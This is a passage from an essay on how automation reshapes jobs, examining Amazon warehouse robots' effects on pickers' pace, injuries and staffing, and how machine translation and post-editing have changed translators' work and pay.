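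The effect of concentration is less certain than it looks from these figures. In simple comparisons that don't use the university ties, it is only 1.3 to 1.9 percent, while the effect of average exposure is 5.7 to 8.7 percent. Hampole and colleagues think errors in measuring AI use hide much of the effect there, and that the errors matter most for concentration because many companies have only a few AI systems. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the focus mechanism depends more on the method than the evidence for displacement does.

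They also found that companies mentioned skills tied to an exposed task about 2 percent less often in later job postings for the same occupation. This fits the idea that workers move to other tasks. Companies that used more AI also grew faster and hired more people. Together, these effects left employment in the highest-paid jobs slightly higher than it would have been otherwise, even though AI could do more of those jobs' tasks. Business and financial occupations lost about 2 percent of their employment share, while legal occupations gained nearly 8 percent.

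The study counts jobs and doesn't show how workers' pay or working days changed. Almost all of its data also come from before generative AI, which can do a wider range of tasks. If generative AI affects the tasks in a job more evenly, workers will have fewer unaffected tasks to move to. McKay (2026) writes in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, published by the Minneapolis Fed, that wages rise on average in occupations with automated tasks, while some workers switch to occupations where they can use their skills better. That average leaves out the people who switched, as do the averages for inventory clerks.

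## Warehousing, where robots took the walking and people kept the picking

Warehouse pickers collect the items in customers' orders from the shelves. Nicholas Anway, then a Harvard student, wrote on the labor law blog OnLabor that pickers in Amazon warehouses without robots often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete floors. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made low, wheeled robots that drive under a set of shelves and lift it. Where Amazon uses these robots, they carry the shelves to pickers, who stand at a station.

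*Vulcan Pick*, a paper by Park, Kulick and other Amazon engineers, describes the work left to pickers. Each set of shelves, called a pod, is a fabric-lined frame about 2.5 meters tall. Its compartments, or bins, typically hold two to eight items behind elastic bands. When a pod arrives, the picker finds the right product in the right bin, pulls it out and puts it in a container that goes on to packing.

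Workers in an old-fashioned stockroom probably took longest to learn where everything was and the quickest way around. At Amazon, software handles both. Items go into the bins more or less at random, so only the software's records show where anything is. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers*, a 2023 paper by Amazon researchers, describes how a program chooses which copy of a product, on which pod, a picker should take. The expert task can be lost without robots. Software and scanners had already replaced the same knowledge among inventory clerks, whose pay then fell behind.

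People kept reaching, gripping and scanning. Gripping is very hard for a robot, but almost any adult can do it. Robots took over the walking, which needs even less expertise, so the average expertise of the job may have risen slightly. But in Autor and Thompson's model, pay depends on how many people can do the hardest remaining task, and nearly everyone can do this one, so the model gives no reason to expect a raise.

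### What the freed time went into

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker who loses one task spends the time doing the others better. Picking leaves little room for better quality, because an item is either the right one or the wrong one. Amazon instead used the time to have workers pick more items. Anway cites a New York Times report that robots raised the average worker's target from around 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400.

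Suppose it takes ten seconds to find, pull out and scan an item, with or without robots. Workers have an hour of breaks in a ten-hour shift.

| | Items an hour | Minutes an hour handling items | Minutes an hour for everything else | Items in a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picker on foot | 100 | 17 | 43 | 900 |
| Picker at a robot station | 350 | 58 | 2 | 3,150 |

The target can more than triple without anyone handling items faster. But the picker's arms, shoulders and back now make three and a half times as many movements, with almost none of the pauses that walking, though tiring, used to give the arms.

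Candace Dixon worked at an Amazon robotic warehouse in 2018 as a stower, the person who fills the pods. She had to scan and place an item every 11 seconds, about 330 an hour, squatting to lift heavy items and climbing a stepladder to put others away. She lifted nearly 100,000 items in two months and was left with bulging discs and chronic back pain, which her doctor blamed entirely on the job. At her quota, that many items take about 34 shifts, so she must have kept close to that pace for most of the two months.

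Amazon timed workers from one scan to the next and recorded the gaps as "time off task," for which managers could discipline them. Workers said they put off going to the bathroom to meet their rate. The robots make a high rate possible, but managers set it, and several American states now regulate such targets. The accounts Anway collected date from around 2018 to 2021 and come largely from people who were hurt, so they don't show what a typical station is like today.

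### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

The best evidence on how robots affected warehouse workers' injuries comes from a 2025 paper in *ILR Review* by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran. They studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe injuries than conventional ones.

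*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, an article from Greenwood's employer, George Mason University, distinguishes severe from non-severe injuries. A severe injury, such as a broken bone or a bad fall, makes the worker miss work. A non-severe one, such as a sprain, a strain or a problem from repeated movement, often leads to lighter duties but no days off. The drop in severe injuries makes sense, since the robots do the heavy lifting and the long walks.

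Whether robots raise or lower total injuries depends on the mix of severe and non-severe injuries without them. For every 100 severe injuries at a conventional site, a robotic one has 60. If the conventional site also has 52 non-severe injuries, the robotic one has 92, and both sites have 152 in all. If the conventional site has more than 52, the robotic site has more injuries in total.

The categories also depend partly on the employer. A worker with a bad sprain counts as a non-severe case if she gets light duties, but as a severe one if the site has no such work and she stays home. If robotic sites offered light duties more readily, they would show this pattern even if people were hurt in the same way. Amazon also didn't choose at random which warehouses to equip with robots, and the robotic ones may stock different goods. Neither problem seems large enough to produce a 77 percent difference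 alone, but either could account for some of it.

Burtch and colleagues found signs that pace explains part of the rise. Non-severe injuries increased especially sharply at robotic sites in busy periods such as Prime Day (Amazon's annual sale) and the winter holidays, when the robots are the same but there are more orders. Warehouses also use more overtime and inexperienced temporary staff in these periods, but that is true of conventional warehouses too. One likely reason for the difference is that a picker on foot is limited by her walking speed, while at a station the next pod can arrive as soon as she has finished with the last.

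The researchers also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at the older warehouses. They described targets two to three times as high in some cases, and work so repetitive that some burned out and others would "zone out." People who post online are not a representative sample, but the same people who complained about the pace preferred the job physically, so they were less likely to be simply venting. The effects of speed and repetition can't be separated in these posts because the robots increased both.

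The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, seems to have reached the opposite conclusion about severe injuries. Anway reports its finding that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54 percent more than the company's other sites. Different definitions probably explain much of the conflict. The coalition has generally counted an injury as serious if it puts the worker on light duties, while Burtch and colleagues counted those cases as non-severe injuries, which rose. If the definitions do explain the conflict, the coalition's figure mostly reflects that same increase.

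### Amazon's reply

The US Senate's labor committee, usually called the HELP Committee, investigated Amazon in 2024 under Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of the company. In its interim report, the committee called sales peaks such as Prime Day a "major cause" of injuries, according to Automated Warehouse's *Warehouse safety can improve with automation, says Locus Robotics*. InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the committee's 2024 report also pointed to a possible link between robot-driven productivity, pressure on workers and injuries. Although the committee accused Amazon of using its size to deny workers a safe workplace, its finding about sales peaks agrees with the academic study.

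In December 2024 Amazon settled a set of cases with OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. Under OSHA's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), Amazon agreed to have ergonomic measures in place across several types of facility but kept the right to contest other cases.

Amazon calls the critical findings flawed and says they rest on outdated data, and most of the criticism does rest on data from 2020 or earlier. According to Amazon figures reported by InternetUA, the company's worldwide rate of recorded injuries has fallen by 43 percent since 2019, and its rate of injuries that led to lost working time has fallen by 70 percent. These are large improvements, but the figures cover the whole company, which changed much else in those years, so they can't show how the robots affected injuries.

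The two figures also don't show what happened to minor injuries, those that caused no lost time. If lost-time cases made up half of all recorded injuries in 2019, the rate of minor injuries fell by only about 16 percent. If they made up more than about 61 percent, the rate of minor injuries rose. An increase would match the pattern in the academic study, though it could also mean that Amazon got better at finding light duties for injured workers.

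Amazon's comparisons of its robotic sites with its other sites are more relevant. The company says its robotic sites had lower rates of both recorded injuries and lost-time injuries in 2022. Fortune (2024) reports Amazon's claim that injuries were 8.5 percent lower at robotic sites in 2023. Burtch and colleagues' data stop in 2020, so they can't be used to check either claim.

Better stations could be part of the reason. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, describes a system in which robots deliver containers at a height between the worker's mid-thigh and chest, so workers there don't need a stepladder to reach the goods, as Dixon did. If so, much of the harm came from how Amazon arranged the remaining job, which an employer can change without giving up the robots.

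Injury records miss some of the harm, because someone who stays home unpaid with a sore back may never appear in the injury rate. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023), a Bloomberg story, reports that more than two-thirds of the American Amazon warehouse workers whom researchers surveyed had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion. The figure covers both kinds of warehouse, so it doesn't show whether robots made a difference.

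### What a robot arm leaves for people

Amazon is now trying to automate the gripping as well. Its Vulcan robot can do much of the work in picking and stowing, two of the most common warehouse roles, according to Fortune (2025). The picking version pushes the elastic bands aside, pulls the item out with a suction cup and drops it on a conveyor. Park and colleagues ran it in a working warehouse for six months from October 2024.

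Software first examines photographs of the bins and decides which orders the robot should attempt. It rejects an item if it can't identify it, if other items block it, if there is no room to lift it over the edge of the bin, or if it has no good surface for suction. Those orders go to human pickers. Even with this filter, the robot couldn't plan a pick for 19 percent of requests, down from more than 60 percent without it.

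Between January and March 2025, the warehouse sent the robot 6,561 requests that had passed the filter:

| What happened | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The robot picked the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| The robot tried and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| The robot found no reliable way to do it and didn't try | 1,270 | 19.4% |
| The bands didn't open, or the system broke down | 134 | 2.0% |

Amazon's reported success rate of 91 percent counts only the 5,157 requests in which the robot tried to pull something out. Park and colleagues also describe a system that can handle up to 80 percent of customer requests. If the filter lets through 80 percent and the robot completes 71.5 percent of those, it picks about 57 percent of all items, and people pick the rest. The trial was also slow. The robot received a little over 12,000 requests in about six hours a day on weekdays, or roughly 16 an hour, though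 the test began with frequent hardware and software problems.

The items that come back to people are mostly awkward ones. They lie under or behind other things, have only a narrow edge facing the front, or look almost identical to a neighbor, such as black and white versions of the same earbuds. Many of these also take a person longer to pick, so a picker with the same hourly target would have to work faster to meet it. The same is true of any queue where a machine takes the quick cases.

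The robot handles items of up to 2.27 kilograms, about five pounds, so heavier ones presumably also stay with people.

Amazon plans to give the robots the top and bottom shelves first, which people can reach only by using a ladder or bending. People would keep the middle shelves and the more difficult items. This is easier on the body, which is not the usual result when work is divided by how hard it is for the machine, because Amazon is also dividing it by how hard it is on the worker. Whether a picker is better off overall depends on whether her target is lowered to allow for the awkward items. Park and colleagues measured the robot's performance, not the work at the manual stations.

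A failed attempt also creates extra work because the warehouse has to send the pod on to a human station, which adds traffic to the floor. *Stow* (2025), an Amazon paper on the companion robot that puts items away, uses the word "amnesty" for an item that falls to the floor. That robot does well when it places items into free space but less well when it has to sweep other items aside to make room, so it too leaves the more crowded bins to people.

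Amazon is introducing its Vulcan robots more slowly than it expected. In May 2025, Fortune reported that Amazon would expand its use of Vulcan in the United States and Germany in 2026, before a worldwide rollout (Hogg, 2025). In October 2026, Scott Dresser, who runs the robotics division, said he expected the expansion in 2027. According to 虎嗅, most of Amazon's more than one million robots still move things around, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up products or packages. The company expects to more than double the number of arms during 2026.

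Amazon's announcement of Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms at one station, is weak evidence of how much warehouse work robots can take over. Greenawalt (2025) wrote in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, published on Amazon's website in October, that the system could already pick, stow and consolidate about 75 percent of the types of item the company stores. By February 25, 2026, Amazon had stopped using it, though the company says the technology will continue in other projects. Even while Blue Jay was in use, handling 75 percent of item types did not necessarily mean doing 75 percent of the work, because a few types can make up most of the orders or most of the difficult picks.

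### Technicians and everyone else

Robots break down, so warehouses need people to repair and watch them. Fortune (2019) describes an early example, clearing fallen items and robot jams from the floor. Amazon's *Senior Mechatronics & Robotics Technician*, a job advertisement for its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, describes a much more skilled job, in which a technician leads others in installing and repairing automated equipment, solves difficult problems and manages projects.

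Warehouses have far fewer jobs overseeing and maintaining robots than picking jobs. Silicon Canals repeats a report that about 100 of the 2,500 employees at one robot-heavy warehouse oversee robots. Amazon's Shreveport warehouse opened in 2024 with about a thousand robots. The company employs roughly 25 percent fewer people there than it would have without the automation, according to internal documents reported by the New York Times and cited by Gizmodo. Revill reports in *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers* that the site needs 30 percent more maintenance and engineering staff.

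To see how these percentages combine, suppose a warehouse would need 2,000 people without the new robots, 60 of them in maintenance and engineering. With the robots it needs 1,500, including 78 technical staff, so it has gained 18 technical jobs and lost 518 others. Even if existing workers filled all the new technical jobs, about one worker in a hundred would move into one. Others could move up later when technicians leave, but the department is small.

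Amazon says it has retrained more than 700,000 employees since 2019, but according to Revill that figure covers various kinds of training, so it is not a count of pickers who became technicians. Some pickers move into such jobs. Futurism's *Warehouse Pigs* reports that Neisha Cruz picked items at a Connecticut warehouse for five years before Amazon trained her to oversee robotic systems. The local radio station 710 KEEL reports in *Automation reaches new heights at the 2.5-million-square-foot Shreveport facility* that some workers now monitor robots from remote offices for 2.5 times their earlier wage. That is an excellent outcome for them, but neither source suggests it is common.

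Picking also teaches nothing about motors or control software, so a picker needs an apprenticeship or other training to qualify for the better job of technician. Most of the exceptions clerks at Cabot Bank moved up within their own job, but technician is a separate occupation at Amazon, and it has not made the picker's job more skilled.

A warehouse can cut jobs without laying off an equal number of workers. Amazon is converting its warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, to the Shreveport design, and an internal analysis found that it may need up to 1,200 fewer workers afterwards. Notebookcheck reports that the company plans to make this reduction mainly by not replacing people who leave. This can work because warehouse turnover is high, but, as at Cabot Bank, it leaves fewer openings for future applicants. Amazon plans to use the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. Average staffing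 had already fallen to 670 people per facility, the lowest in 16 years, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses*.

In IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026), Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, said he couldn't tell whether robots would one day take over warehouse work, or even his own job. Workers there have been moving into technical roles. According to Anway, the serious injury rate at an Amazon warehouse in Tracy nearly quadrupled in the four years after it introduced robots.

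The effect on pickers' pay is harder to determine. There does not seem to be a direct comparison of pay in robotic and conventional warehouses for people with the same job and experience. The higher targets do show how the gain could be divided. If a picker earns $20 an hour and picks 100 items an hour, the labor for each item costs 20 cents. At 350 items an hour, it costs under 6 cents. The employer could raise her pay by 10 percent, to $22, and still cut the labor cost per item by more than two-thirds. In the task model, the employer has no need to do so as long as plenty of people can do the job, although a faster and more monotonous job might need higher pay to keep people from quitting.

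### Moving people as the work moves

In 2026 Amazon also began to automate managers' decisions about who should work where. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) describes internal documents that Business Insider obtained. The system, called Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing about every three minutes and identifies workers who could move from quiet stations to busy ones. An individual worker would move much less often than that.

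The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. Amazon says that these numbers are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models, and that managers stay in charge. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), published a month later, casts doubt on the claim about managers. It reports that they had repeatedly overridden, disabled or dodged such systems. Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change their behavior, and its plans made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026.

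Managers objected that the software misses what is happening on the floor and overreacts to brief slowdowns. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* explains that they also worried it would leave their own areas short of people. Some found "loopholes" to add staff hours. Some of these overrides were surely good judgment and others were managers protecting their own numbers, but the documents don't show how many there were of each. Strict enforcement would remove managers' discretion over the part of their job that depends most on knowing the building.

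The system's effect on pickers depends on its purpose. Greenwood and his coauthors recommend rotating people between tasks to reduce strain, and software that tracks where everyone is could do that well, moving someone from picking to packing before her shoulder hurts. But in the documents, the measure of success is labor hours saved. A quiet few minutes at a station count as overstaffing, though now that robots do the walking, those minutes are much of the rest a picker gets between breaks.

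## Translation, where the machine drafts and the translator corrects

Machine translation takes over drafting, which is most of what translators train for, whereas no picker had trained for the walking that Amazon's robots took over. In post-editing, the translator still reads the original sentence and works out what it means, but the machine does most of the writing in the other language.

Since the 1990s, many translators have used programs that store past translations and suggest them when a similar sentence comes up. Machine translation writes new sentences, and these have mostly read smoothly since about 2016, when Google switched to neural networks. According to the annual European Language Industry Survey, cited by Lesznyák (2026) in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, machine translation's share of professional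 translation rose from just over 30 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2024 and more than 50 percent in 2025. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. More agreed than disagreed that their own work had shifted from translating to post-editing, or correcting machine translations.

### One sentence of a contract

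ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing, distinguishes two levels. In light post-editing, the translator only makes the text understandable, which is enough for an engineer who wants to know what a supplier's email is about. In full post-editing, the result should be comparable to a human translation, which is what a company needs when it publishes a manual. Some clients order light post-editing, which is cheaper, but expect the quality of full post-editing. In *What do professional translators think about post-editing?* (Guerberof Arenas, 2013), a translator complained of this and said that such jobs did not pay in the long run.

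In an invented example, a German contract includes the clause "Der Vertrag verlängert sich um ein Jahr, wenn er nicht spätestens drei Monate vor Ablauf gekündigt wird," and the machine translates it as "The contract is extended by one year unless it is terminated within three months of expiry." The English reads smoothly, but the German means that the customer must cancel at least three months before the contract expires. A customer who relied on the English might cancel a month before the end and be bound for another year.

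The post-editor can find this mistake only by reading the German and checking the outcome, the condition and the deadline against the English. She also has to reconsider "terminated," because the customer gives notice three months before the contract ends, but the contract still runs to its end. A correct version would say "unless either party gives notice at least three months before it expires." Then she checks that the other clauses use the same word for notice. In light post-editing, she would fix the deadline and the notice and leave the rest. In full post-editing, she might also change "is extended" to "renews" because the client's other contracts use that word.

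Typing the correction takes the translator a few seconds. She spends most of her time reading the draft and comparing it with the source text, so she would have needed nearly as long if the machine had been right.

### What a lower word rate does to hourly pay

Most translators are freelancers, and many get work through agencies, which usually pay by the word. If post-editing lowers the word rate by a share *d* and raises the translator's speed by a share *g*, her hourly pay is multiplied by

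*(1 − d) × (1 + g)*

If a translator's per-word rate is cut by a fraction *d*, she needs a speed gain of *d ÷ (1 − d)* to earn as much per hour as before. A 40 percent cut requires her to work 67 percent faster, and a 50 percent cut requires her to work twice as fast.

In Belgium, post-editing pays about 40 percent less per word than translation. For *Lost in compensation* (2025), Girletti and Lefer surveyed 176 freelancers there in the summer of 2024, and 194 in Switzerland between October 2024 and January 2025. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. At those rates, the 17-word German clause earns a translator €1.70 and a post-editor €1.02. To make €40 an hour, the translator can spend about two and a half minutes on the clause and the post-editor about a minute and a half. The averages leave out the discounts that agencies take for sentences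 similar to earlier translations. Agencies took these discounts somewhat more often for post-editing, so the real gap may be a little wider.

Researchers have measured the speed gain by logging translators' keystrokes and pauses. Plitt and Masselot (2010), in *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context*, tested twelve translators for the software company Autodesk. The translators worked 74 percent faster on average with a statistical system, the kind that came before neural networks. Toral, Wieling and Way (2018), in *Post-editing Effort of a Novel with Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, had six professionals translate a chapter of a fantasy novel from English into Catalan. The table applies Belgium's 40 percent cut to both results.

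| Text and system | Speed gain | Hourly pay after a 40% cut | Cut that would leave hourly pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software texts, statistical system, average | 74% | 4% higher | 43% |
| The same test, translator who gained least | 20% | 28% lower | 17% |
| The same test, translator who gained most | 131% | 39% higher | 57% |
| Novel, statistical system | 18% | 29% lower | 15% |
| Novel, neural system | 36% | 18% lower | 26% |

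The average translator in the Autodesk test would have earned slightly more, but a translator of novels would have earned much less, even with the better system. A fair discount would therefore vary with the text and the translator.

These systems are much weaker than those that write drafts today, so current gains may well be larger. But better drafts don't necessarily speed up work proportionally. Terribile (2024), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analyzed 90 million words that 879 linguists had handled for one translation company that used neural systems. Post-editing was usually but not always faster, and speeds varied so much that averages could mislead. How much text a person changed was a poor guide to how long the job took, which makes sense if most of the time goes into reading. Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017), in *Translation Methods and Experience*,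 tracked the eye movements of people working on newspaper articles and found translating and post-editing more alike than they had expected.

The formula also assumes that the whole job speeds up. Suppose a translator spends six hours on a 3,000-word text, four and a half on the sentences and the rest on looking up terms, asking the client questions and sending the invoice. At €0.10 a word, she earns €300, or €50 an hour. If post-editing makes the work on the sentences 67 percent faster, the job takes 4.2 hours and pays €180, or about €43 an hour. To get back to €50, she would have to go through the sentences more than twice as fast as she did without the machine draft.

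A post-editor who earns as much per hour as before still needs more work to earn the same in a year. A translator who handles 300,000 words a year at 500 words an hour earns €30,000 in 600 hours. If her per-word rate falls by 40 percent and her speed rises by 67 percent, the same words earn her €18,000 in 360 hours, and she needs 500,000 words to match her old income. Many translators can't find that much work. In *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025), 212 British and other translators answered an open question about what affects their working lives, and 78 of them said they didn't have enough work.

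### Who keeps the time saved

A translator who chooses to use machine translation and still charges her full rate keeps the whole gain. If she works 36 percent faster at €0.10 a word, she earns 36 percent more an hour. If an agency sends her the same machine draft and pays €0.06 a word, she earns 18 percent less an hour than she did translating without it at her full rate.

Agencies have often decided whether translators use machine translation. Lesznyák describes a 2021 survey of 150 translators by the Hungarian agency Hunnect. Of those who had post-edited machine translation, 78 percent said they did so because an agency told them to, and 14 percent said it was their own decision. According to Girletti and Lefer, freelancers' own use of machine translation has since risen significantly. But the gain from it may not last, since clients who learn that translators work faster can ask for a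 discount.

Paying by the hour instead moves the risk of a bad draft to the client. Among freelancers who answered the question, 59 of 81 in Belgium and 76 of 94 in Switzerland thought hourly rates suited post-editing best. Belgian agencies mostly paid by the word anyway. Swiss post-editors more often worked directly for companies and organizations, without an agency, and these clients typically paid by the hour. They paid an average of 94 Swiss francs (about €99) an hour for post-editing, slightly more than the 90 francs for checking a human translation. Prices and wages are much higher in Switzerland than in Belgium, so rates in the two countries are hard to compare, and the Swiss figure for post-editing comes from only 25 people. Still, these rates show that some clients pay for correction as skilled work.

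Satisfaction differs accordingly, with 60 percent of respondents in Switzerland satisfied with their income as language professionals, compared with 38 percent in Belgium. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) reports that only 21 percent in Belgium were satisfied with what they earned from post-editing for agencies, the lowest figure for any service or type of client. By contrast, in Guerberof Arenas's 2013 study of 24 translators, ten of the 18 who had been paid for post-editing thought the pay was fair. Typical rates were then 50 to 70 percent of the translation rate, about the same as in Belgium in 2024. One translator was content with 70 percent because she worked twice as fast, which raised her hourly pay by 40 percent. The two groups are too different to show how opinions changed over time, but they do show that a discount of this size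 does not always cause resentment.

Official rates can also stay the same while a translator's pay falls. Belgian agencies paid about €0.10 a word for translation in both 2018 and 2024, so the rate fell only through inflation. But if an agency moves half of a freelancer's words from translation to post-editing, her average rate drops 20 percent, from €0.10 to €0.08, even though the agency hasn't lowered any of its listed rates.

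ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2024* (2024) was the first in its series in which freelancers reported an overall fall in prices and activity. But Girletti and Lefer cite a 2024 survey by the European Language Council in which about 70 percent of some 600 respondents said that their rates had risen or held steady. All these surveys rely on volunteers, often recruited through professional associations, so they mostly miss people who have given up translating and may over-represent those with a grievance.

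### Liking the work and disliking the terms

Sakamoto and colleagues analyzed survey answers from 381 members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, collected in August and September 2024. Post-editing made up an average of 23.5 percent of the respondents' translation work. A third did none, and for 18 percent it made up more than half of their work.

Members who did more post-editing were more willing to take it on. Sakamoto and colleagues write in their summary that these members also enjoyed it more, but in their detailed results they instead list these members' better opinion of translation technology and of machine translation's usefulness. The average member did not enjoy post-editing, rating the statement "I enjoy doing post-editing work" 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

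Translators who did more post-editing also tended to report less use of their skills, worse relations with agencies and clients, less control over their work, less contact with colleagues, lower wellbeing and a stronger feeling that their pay was unfair. The link was strongest for use of skills. A translator can therefore come to like post-editing but still feel overqualified for it or dislike what agencies pay for it.

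Post-editing may not have caused these problems. A translator who loses a well-paying client may accept post-editing from an agency to replace the lost work, and she would have felt less in control before she started post-editing. Members with more direct clients felt more in control and better paid, and they were less keen to post-edit. Part of the harm that seems to come from post-editing may therefore come from working for agencies. To separate the two, researchers would need to follow the same translators as their mix of work changed.

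Willingness to post-edit starts to decline among translators with more than about ten years' experience, who learned the job before neural systems arrived. Translators with a degree in translation were more willing than those without one, and translators of scientific texts were more willing than those who work in the humanities. In the 2013 study, seven of 24 translators liked machine translation, nine disliked it and eight were indifferent. Those who liked it said that it kept terms consistent and spared them constant typing, which one called "physically advantageous." Post-editing may be better than translating from scratch for a translator with sore wrists who works on repetitive manuals.

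Overall satisfaction is still fairly high, at 64 percent in Belgium and 73 percent in Switzerland. Translators there mentioned fulfilling work and the freedom of freelancing. In the British survey, members scored higher than university staff had in 2019 on every aspect of working life except control. About two-thirds expected to stay in the profession for at least five years, and their willingness to post-edit made no clear difference. Some of this satisfaction comes from the translating they still do, so it is weak evidence of how satisfying a job that consists only of correcting would be.

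### Why correction looks easy

In Autor and Thompson's model, post-editing should not lower pay by letting more people into the job, because the hardest remaining task still takes about as much knowledge of German as writing the sentence did. That task is noticing that a deadline in the English text contradicts the one in the German text. Yet the word rate for post-editing is 40 percent lower.

One reason is that a client who can't read German can't tell a careful translation from a careless one, at least until a dispute arises. Someone with poor German could tidy up the English in the machine's draft of a contract and return a version that looks finished. Careful post-editors then compete with people who can't do the job properly, and the price moves toward what those people charge.

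Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this is happening to freelancers in general. Clients ask AI for the text, code or translation, then hire a freelancer to correct its faults for less than they once paid for original work. They think almost anyone could make the corrections, although finding a plausible-looking mistake can take more care than starting from scratch. Freelancers also learn mainly through paid work, and the hours they spend repairing drafts don't improve their writing. This is a position paper based on interviews that are still under way, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

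Experiments suggest that the discount may not depend only on how difficult clients think the work is. In *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), participants set lower pay for workers who had used AI, even when the quality of the work was the same. Rajpal attributes this to the impression that AI users put in less effort and contributed less to the work. The penalty was weaker where contracts made it harder to cut pay. If clients behave in the same way, translators have a reason to hide their use of machine translation, but post-editors can't hide it because their job title reveals it.

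The experiments leave out competition among clients for workers. If good post-editors became scarce, agencies would have to pay them more, whatever the agencies thought of the work. But agencies can hire freelancers anywhere, and Swiss respondents complained of much cheaper competitors abroad. Translators could agree on minimum rates, but competition law may prevent this.

A discount can also be fair. If post-editing takes 36 percent less time, a client who pays 36 percent less per word is paying the same hourly wage. In a focus group that Girletti and Lefer cite, representatives of eight British translation companies acknowledged that word rates have pitfalls for freelancers but considered hourly rates even less useful. Hourly rates make it harder to quote a price in advance, and a slow worker costs more.

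### Fewer translators or slower growth

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared local labor markets in the United States from 2010 to 2023. Translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more, by about 0.7 percentage points for each additional percentage point of use. They estimate that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have been created over the period.

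Jobs that were never created are harder to count than layoffs. Places where people use Google Translate a lot may differ in other ways, such as trade or immigration. American statistics also count translators together with interpreters, who work with speech and were barely affected by machine translation at the time. If interpreting kept growing, written translation may have done worse than the total. Almost all the data predate the large language models that many clients now use directly.

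More recent signs come mostly from surveys. According to ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), fewer than half of freelance translators considered their work a viable long-term career, and 23 percent were considering leaving. Half of the translation companies said AI had directly hurt their business, because clients outsourced less or post-editing rates fell. In a Quebec survey in late 2025, 29.4 percent of the 197 respondents were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and another 17.8 percent were undecided. Bowker and Rodrigues add that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030. People who are thinking of leaving may stay, though, and almost half of the Quebec respondents had more than 20 years' experience, so some will soon retire anyway.

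Freelancers whose work is exposed to AI have also lost contracts and earnings on online platforms, according to research that Rajpal cites. Top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest. That finding covers several occupations, but it casts doubt on the common advice that translators can protect themselves by being very good.

Specializing and finding direct clients may protect translators better. Belgian freelancers charged direct clients an average of €0.12 a word for translation and agencies €0.10, and the difference was much larger in Switzerland. Researchers cited by Lesznyák interviewed experts at the top of the market and found far less machine translation and post-editing than they had expected. In the Hungarian survey of 2021, 21 percent of clients forbade machine translation altogether. Both findings predate today's systems, but clients still have a reason to pay for careful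 translation of contracts, medical texts and advertising. Many translators would like to move to such clients, but the European survey found that most of those hopes had not been fulfilled.

Translators are still in demand in some places. The Irish Times' *The focus is finding people from Ireland* (2026) describes a push by the EU's institutions in October to recruit English translators, which is difficult because few Irish pupils study two or more foreign languages. The EU is an unusual employer because it needs versions of its laws that courts can rely on, so its vacancies are little help to someone who translates hotel websites.

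Demand can also move from human translation to services other than post-editing. Human translation fell from 41 percent of the services that clients requested from European companies in 2021 to 31 percent in 2022. Lesznyák notes that other services, such as technical writing and multimedia work, made up the difference. Post-editing grew afterwards, from 12 percent to 16 percent the following year. Only some of the affected translators therefore become post-editors. Others now write advertising copy, teach, or analyze language for AI developers, and some no longer work with languages.

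### Will anyone correct the drafts?

Most machine translation has never had a human corrector. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). Checking them all would take ten million post-editors if each checked 100,000 words a month. Colliander adds that machine translation is now so good that more and more people are considering removing the human translator, just as the remaining errors become harder to find.

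Rajpal expects correction to be automated next, leaving people who spent years on it without their old skills or new ones. The speed of recent progress makes this plausible. CIOL's *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), slides from Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists, describes progress over the previous year as significantly faster than expected, including in Arabic and Chinese. Linguists used to reassure one another that AI was bad at such languages, but the institute says this is probably no longer true for a growing number of them.

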